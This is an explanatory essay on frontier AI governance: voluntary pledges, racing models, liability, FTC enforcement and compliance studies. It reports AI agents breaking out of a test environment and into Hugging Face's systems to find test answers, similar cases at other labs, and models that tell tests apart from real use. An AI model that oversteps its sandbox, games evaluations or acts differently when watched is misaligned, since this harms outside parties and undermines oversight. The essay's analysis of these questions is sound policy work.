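# Outside regulation of frontier AI, and how to get companies to adopt useful safety measures

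## What is frontier AI, and who sets its safety rules today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems companies build on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, interpret an image and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did a single job. The companies that train frontier models (frontier developers) have so far written most of the safety rules they follow. Each largely decides for itself what to test a new model for, how much risk to accept and when to release it.

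Pressure to change this grew through 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that advocacy groups, technical experts and some industry leaders are urging the US Congress to step in. Their case starts from the weakness of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires a company to make or keep. The company itself judges whether it has kept its promise, and can rewrite the promise once it becomes expensive. They propose outside regulation, meaning binding rules that a public authority sets and enforces.

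A law does not make AI safer by itself, however. If a statute requires each developer to publish a plan for preventing disasters, a company can have its lawyers write an impressive one while its engineers work exactly as before. This is paper compliance, which meets the letter of a rule without reducing the risk the rule addresses. An outside authority would struggle to notice it, because the training, the testing and much of the use of a model happen inside the company. Binding rules therefore do little unless they require measures that work, and unless companies have some buy-in, meaning a willingness to carry out a measure for its purpose and not only for show. But rules strict enough to bind a reluctant company can also weaken buy-in by leading a willing one to treat safety as a matter for its legal department.

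### The models and the companies that build them

Frontier models learn their abilities from data instead of having them written by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains the process. Developers feed very large amounts of data to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to improve the outputs. These learned strengths are numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Others guard them closely, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the company puts around it.

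A model has no design drawings for an inspector to study, as a bridge does. Even its developer learns what it can do largely by testing it after training, and the tests are imperfect. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A public authority would face the same difficulty with less access and fewer specialists.

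On the other hand, it would have few companies to watch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, still often called xAI) as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, because they compete on capability despite having less hardware.

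### The harms at issue

Most proposals for outside regulation of frontier AI aim at catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm such as mass deaths or damage above a billion dollars. Laws define this risk differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that the current US state bills set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The European Union counts more kinds of harm, including disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights.

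The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations when Bengio and colleagues finished their review. The same capabilities help defenders find and fix flaws, and the review did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Biological weapons are a more uncertain case. Models can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a weapon, and released them with additional safeguards. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help. An attacker still needs materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much of an obstacle that still is.

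Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Their evidence stopped at December 2025, so their judgement doesn't account for the incidents of summer 2026.

AI-automated AI research matters mainly because it could bring the other harms sooner. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones. If models took over most of the research, capabilities could grow faster than people could test them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in autumn 2026 to slow down, citing the beginnings of this process as one reason. Much of the work would take place through internal deployment, a company's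 own use of a model before or without public release, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that tries to address this problem. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth and maintain human oversight.

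### Two events in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of the model's hacking abilities. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

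Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) gave the same reason. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified through its verification programme.

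Defenders of voluntary rules can fairly cite this case, since a company chose to hold back its best model, but that choice did not bind anyone else. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, potentially to people not committed to using them safely. The announcement also influenced the US government, which had until then opposed most regulation of AI. The White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, CSIS found, and in June settled on a voluntary version.

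The July incident at Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets, involved no public release. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models that users download.

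Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to test how well several of its models could hack. One was a research model it never meant to release. The agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". In its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents without proper safeguards could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

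The damage was limited and people regained control, so the incident falls well short of the loss-of-control scenarios above. It is still evidence that a developer's internal work is not only the developer's concern, because Hugging Face had no part in the test. Its staff had already detected and stopped the intrusion on their side when OpenAI's teams contacted them. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The firm that ran Meta's test blamed a misconfigured test environment and said the model had not escaped from a sealed one.

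### From company policy to licence

Several arrangements lie between a company's private decision and a government licence. They differ in who writes the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it.

A company's own policy is the loosest of them. It is usually a safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The developer can also amend its framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company reported tests relating to it in the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview.

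In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise in public. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia did so on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model during training and deployment
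- an internal team that checks those controls
- a third-party audit, meaning an examination by an organisation that is not part of the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the first deadlines in December. They are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

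Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work out shared safety practices, but the Forum cannot fine members that ignore them. Full self-regulation, in which an industry both sets and enforces its own rules, would require that power or a similar one.

Co-written codes involve public authority. Independent experts drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, for example, with contributions from developers, academics and civil society groups. Developers may decline to sign the code, but the EU AI Act, the law behind it, applies to them either way.

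California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The state can seek fines from developers that break the law.

Licensing goes furthest, because a company must get permission before it acts. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, a bill from US senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress has not passed it. OpenAI itself argued for licensing in 2023.

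American practice in late 2026 does not fit this scale well. The federal scheme is officially voluntary, and a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. But the administration has not published the framework that governs the review, and Nolan reported that only a handful of companies took part in discussions about it. The government has also gone beyond voluntary measures. In June it issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

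Critics from different political camps have described this arrangement as licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote that Trump had taken control of releases through the functional equivalent of licensing, without explicit authority from Congress.

Britain's scheme is more clearly voluntary. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers to submit them, and Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mondaq described this as a first for a major model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether an American developer could withhold a model from the US government without repercussions while the US framework stays secret.

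## Why might a company that wants to be safe still do too little?

A company's managers can care about safety and still spend less on it than the public would want. An accident with a frontier model could hurt people who never dealt with the company, and could cost more than the company is worth. Customers and regulators struggle to see how safe a model is, so extra care may earn little reward. Extra care also takes time, and less careful rivals can pull ahead in the meantime.

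Most reasoning about these problems treats a company as if it wanted only profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, don't believe this but assume it as a worst case, because a company's other motives will usually favour more care. How much those motives can achieve depends on how strong the financial incentive is to take less care.

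### Harm to outsiders, and the limit on what a company can pay

A company tends to lose sales when its product injures buyers, but it may lose nothing when the product injures somebody else. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Hugging Face was such an outsider when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that companies have less reason to prevent a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

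Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory research on controlling AI costs a lot up front, while rivals can often use the results. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay for this kind of safety research.

Liability law is supposed to make a company treat outsiders' losses as its own, by requiring it to pay for all the harm it causes. This doesn't work for a catastrophe, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

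Suppose that skipping a safety step earns a company $3 billion and raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That adds $10 billion to society's expected losses, far more than the $3 billion gain. But the company is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that, so skipping the step adds only $1 billion to its own expected losses. It expects to come out $2 billion ahead, so it skips the step.

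This happens even though the courts in the example are perfect and would take everything the company owned. On these numbers, fear of ruin would be enough only for a company worth more than $3 trillion. If courts held the company responsible in only half of such cases, the threshold would be $6 trillion.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that such companies take less care. How far this problem applies to frontier AI depends on the size of the accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, considered damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid that amount. Several AI startups probably could not have in 2025, although the leading ones have grown a great deal since. Trout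 concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main problem, reversing an earlier view.

That seems right for a $20 billion accident, and more so for one that just meets the billion-dollar threshold in the US state bills. But it doesn't hold for losses in the trillions, which no company could pay. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent against the largest accidents, where the public has the most at stake.

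A bankrupt company's owners also lose its future profits, which can make them more careful than if they stood to lose only its current assets. (The $1 trillion in the example is a market value, so it already includes those profits.) Trout draws here on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which the effect depends on what the owners fear. If they mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit, they may take more care than the public needs. If they mainly fear running out of money, they take less care than they would because of limited assets alone, since spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A startup that loses billions a year and depends on investors who expect rapid growth is probably more afraid of falling behind than of a rare disaster.

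### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose some customers would pay 5 percent more for a model that was less likely to fail badly. A company that built such a model could charge the extra 5 percent only if customers could tell that model apart from the others. Otherwise both kinds would sell at the same price, and the careful company would earn nothing extra for the months of testing it paid for.

Askell and colleagues compare customers to people trying to judge the safety of aviation software. Customers can wait and see which products fail, which works tolerably well for small, frequent faults but doesn't help with a catastrophe that might happen once.

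Customers can already see fairly well how reliable AI is in everyday use. Trout notes that anyone can look up how often a chatbot presents false claims as fact, and that reviewers document problems with the code it writes. Business customers have a harder time judging a system, because deploying it widely can have consequences they did not foresee. A company with a limited safety budget therefore has a commercial reason to spend it on faults that customers notice.

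There is some indirect evidence that this happens. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Trout cites, 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples of such research included biased decisions, a common and relatively small harm. Trout takes this as a sign that rare catastrophes are the neglected part. But the survey measured opinions about priorities, not what companies spend. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that economic theory predicts underinvestment in safety but that empirical evidence is scarce.

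Askell and colleagues warn that a developer overconfident about its model may invest too little in safety without deciding to. They also warn that a regulator unable to assess the risk may be either too strict or too lenient. So the information problem supports outside regulation only if the regulator can learn more than customers can.

### The race

A company would have to think about its rivals even if it could pay for all the harm it caused and its customers could see everything it did. The table gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two companies that each choose whether to be careful.

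| | Company B is careful | Company B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **Company A cuts corners** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B is careful, A earns 13 by cutting corners and 10 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 8 by doing the same and 6 by being careful. A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful.

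Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would prefer the top left cell, but neither can get there alone. The table leaves out any additional harm to the public. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development. A penalty of more than $3 billion for cutting corners would make taking care the better choice in both columns.

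It might seem that the companies only need to trust each other. Askell and colleagues give a formula that tests this. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Care pays for A if

10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 13*p* + 8(1 − *p*).

The left side is smaller by 2 + *p*, whatever *p* is. Trusting B to be careful does not help, and even makes cutting corners slightly more tempting, because a careful rival is easier to overtake. The profits have to change first. Suppose that customers leave a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful, so that it earns 9 instead of 13. Being careful is then more profitable for A whenever *p* is above two thirds. Trust now matters a great deal, and anything that shows A what B is really doing can change A's decision.

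Repetition can also keep both companies careful. Companies release one model after another, so B can punish A later. If B responds to one lapse by cutting corners ever after, A gains 3 once and then loses 2 in every following round. A does better by staying careful as long as it values a dollar in the next round at 60 cents or more today. This works only if B notices the lapse and there is a next round that A cares about. A company that expects one big lead to decide the market permanently will behave as if the game were played once.

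All of this assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be, so they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists argue that they often do better. But the race depends more on whether leaders of AI companies believe in a large first-mover advantage than on whether it exists. Trout argues that they do believe in it, and points to their public statements about what is at stake and to the prices investors pay for shares in their companies.

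Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies to sell. If so, competition leads to such a race only when companies don't face these costs.

Even companies with no interest in profit could release a dangerous model because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five well-meaning developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is about 23 percent. A second opinion before release might lower that chance.

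### What formal models of the race find

In the table, taking care is the losing choice because of the numbers someone chose. Formal models instead start with assumptions about what companies want and know, and derive how much care they take. The models below are theoretical, and their results don't measure real companies.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

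Each team weighs two effects of being a little less safe. It becomes more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

where *s* is the safety level, *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the range over which their skill varies. The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival's success and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster. When the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

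When the spread of skill (*μ*) and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving enmity makes the two-team race completely safe, but the five-team race still ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If skill varies widely enough, no team cuts corners, because doing so would rarely change who wins.

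More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two fierce rivals learns its own skill level, or both teams' levels, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. This would be an argument against making frontier developers more open, but the teams in this model choose only once and cannot respond to each other afterwards.

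Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by modeling two companies that can respond to each other at any time by speeding up or pausing. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the companies will hold themselves to the pace of safety research without government involvement.

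Whether companies hold back depends on how the risk from racing compares with the extra profit growth it brings. In one example, safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If the risk from racing, measured as a rate over time, is below 0.5, both companies gain more from racing than they expect to lose, and restraint cannot last. If it is above 1, racing cannot last, because a leader does better by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 0.5 and 1, either restraint or racing can last, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

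In the paper's example from that middle range, the risk is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make it race, although both companies would be better off if both held back. A common rule might not need large penalties here, since each company mainly needs to know that the other will comply.

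The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may go on racing at a level of risk that is terrible for everybody else. Restraint also depends on companies seeing each other's progress. A company that can develop an AI model internally for a long time before deploying it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range, companies hold back only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse about information, but the newer result looks like the better guide to frontier AI, where companies do watch and respond to one another. It also gives a reason to make internal deployment visible.

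*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that making the potential disaster larger does nothing to slow the race. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, so the harm cancels out when each company compares waiting with deploying. This is plausible if a company expects the same disaster whether it or a rival goes first, but not if its own restraint lowers the odds of disaster, as it does for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

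In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of companies ignoring harm to others. Gan considers three companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company sets its speed by deciding how much computing power to put into more capable models. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

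Gan asks how much a one-month delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. When a common rule covers three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard is enough. (Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.) A company racing the other two demands 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 points make up for the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 come from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 7.5 come from wanting to beat them.

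| Gan's illustrative scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Being faster wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took both figures in the first row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed, so the row is not a forecast. Comparing the rows is more informative, but each cause's share of the gap between the race and the common rule depends on which cause Gan removes first, because the two multiply each other. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger its own research creates, the prize accounts for only 39 percent.

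Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less benefit than it would from a rule that applied to every company. Gan also finds that requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent. The requirement loses some of its effect because the companies respond by racing faster. Gan makes the same objection to the White House Accord, which asks for audits but sets no limit on speed.

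In this model, delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn more about safety. Otherwise, going slower would only lengthen the period of danger, so the racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

### Forces that pull the other way

Pressure from customers is probably a company's strongest everyday reason to take care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Trout similarly argues that a company that eliminated false statements by its chatbot would win a great deal of business. Customer pressure is enough when the customer suffers the harm, can see the difference between products and can switch. It does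 little for the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen, because they were never the developer's customers.

Reputation gives a company a somewhat broader reason to be careful, since it can lose public trust by harming people who bought nothing from it. The first *International AI Safety Report* said that over the long term this could outweigh the pressure to release quickly. But reputation only works this way if people notice failures and can tell who caused them, and if the company expects to be in business long enough to suffer the consequences. Research that Trout reviews also finds that reputation works less well as competition increases. Rare disasters pose a more basic problem, because a careless developer and a careful one have the same clean record until the first disaster happens.

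Employees see things inside the company that customers cannot, and frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people. California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so a threat to leave is credible. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned. The episode is good evidence that staff have power, but they used it to bring him back, not to obtain a safety measure. Employees can force a company to take more care if many of them agree about a danger and management cannot easily replace them. But many also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial interest in it doing well against competitors.

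Lawsuits can push a company to protect people who aren't its customers, because injured outsiders can sue. Trout finds that liability matters most for these victims, since the market gives the company so little reason to protect them. The threat of a suit is a serious deterrent when the harm has an identifiable victim and a traceable cause, and when the company can pay. Many accidents costing millions or even billions of dollars would meet these conditions. For much larger harms, as in the $10 trillion example, the company could not pay the full damages, so the threat deters it less. Courts are also slow, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they could keep up if AI advanced very rapidly.

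One company's accident could also ruin the whole industry. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public anger and new regulation hurt every nuclear operator in the United States. The operators realised they were "hostages of each other" (a phrase Trout quotes from a history of the period) and began to police one another's safety. Frontier developers have reason to fear something similar, and there are few enough of them to organise.

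The fear that one company's accident will hurt the whole industry is a weaker incentive for safety than it seems. Suppose an accident would cost each of five developers $50 billion in lost business. A developer that cuts corners risks $50 billion of its own money and $200 billion of its competitors', so it would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss and none of the public's. The fear can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. Fear for the industry is enough to make companies careful when they can inspect one another and somebody can punish the worst of them. The nuclear operators had a federal regulator that could revoke a licence, and they started inspecting one another only after the Three Mile Island accident.

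## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Unlike the nuclear operators, frontier developers have worked mostly under voluntary commitments. Since 2023, groups of them have made four main joint pledges to governments, and many developers have also published safety frameworks.

It is hard to tell whether companies have kept these promises. Some are so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them, and others concern work that nobody outside the company can see. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the oldest pledge and found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies had promised. The companies may have done the rest without publishing it.

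### The four joint pledges

President Joe Biden's White House announced the first pledge on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. They would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another
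- protect unreleased model weights against theft
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they suit
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider could check whether a company kept a few of these commitments, such as publishing a report on its model's limits. Others set no minimum, so a company that commits to "investing in cybersecurity" can meet that commitment by spending almost any amount.

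The scope was also narrower than the announcement suggested. Wang and colleagues note that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signer's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024. All the signers intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

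In May 2024, 16 companies made a much more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the large American developers, Samsung, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

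This wording is the closest the joint pledges come to a promise to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. It may consult its government "as appropriate". The signers also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore set its thresholds so high that it never has to stop, and still keep its promise.

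The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter and mostly concerns who checks whom. It lists four layers, from internal controls to a board committee, that "we believe each company should implement". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* presents the criticism of a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The official writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has violated a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly and work on standards.

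That reading is slightly too harsh, because the signers did make a commitment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which they call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But they didn't specify how good the controls and audits have to be. National Law Review points out that the Accord contains no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish results, and that no federal agency supervises it. The Accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it doesn't identify any situation in which a company must hold a model back.

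Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord's first deadlines have not yet passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies have kept to it.

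Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Developers and governments together would publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. The governments also promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

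Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the international declaration on AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

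### Can the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can in some cases face legal action in the US. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. When the first pledge came out, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that companies could face action under Section 5 if they broke their public commitments. The FTC had already treated other companies' broken public promises as possible violations.

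Suppose a company tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could call the statement deceptive because it was specific and false and could have influenced a customer's choice. The agency wouldn't have to show that the model had hurt anyone. It would have a much weaker case against a company that had only said it believed every developer should have outside audits.

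A company can also drop a promise openly, and once it announces the change, it is no longer deceiving new customers. The FTC can therefore use Section 5 to punish a company for pretending to keep a promise, but can rarely use it to make the company keep the promise.

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has promised nothing. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The ban might cover some careless releases. It fits less well when the danger is a remote chance of catastrophe, or when the victim is another company whose systems an AI agent has entered.

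Penalties usually come late. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. But for a first violation of Section 5 alone, the agency normally has to obtain an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek fines if the company then violates that order.

The FTC may soon show how far it is willing to go. On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, lists safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards among the subjects. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also wants some marketing material,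 where it would look for claims that the companies' conduct contradicted.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC's chairman also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. An aggressive test case over safety promises therefore seems possible but not especially likely.

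### What companies can show for the 2023 pledge

With no official monitoring, the best evidence on the first pledge comes from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to look for weaknesses. They searched for answers in what the 16 signers had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements.

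OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 52 percent, according to the published abstract. The full text gives both 54 and 53.3 percent, but the individual scores it lists average 52.5, so 52 is the better figure.

The signers did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these companies may still protect their weights. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences, since the details could help thieves. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

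The method could also be too generous. Companies scored very well on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. All 16 got credit for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

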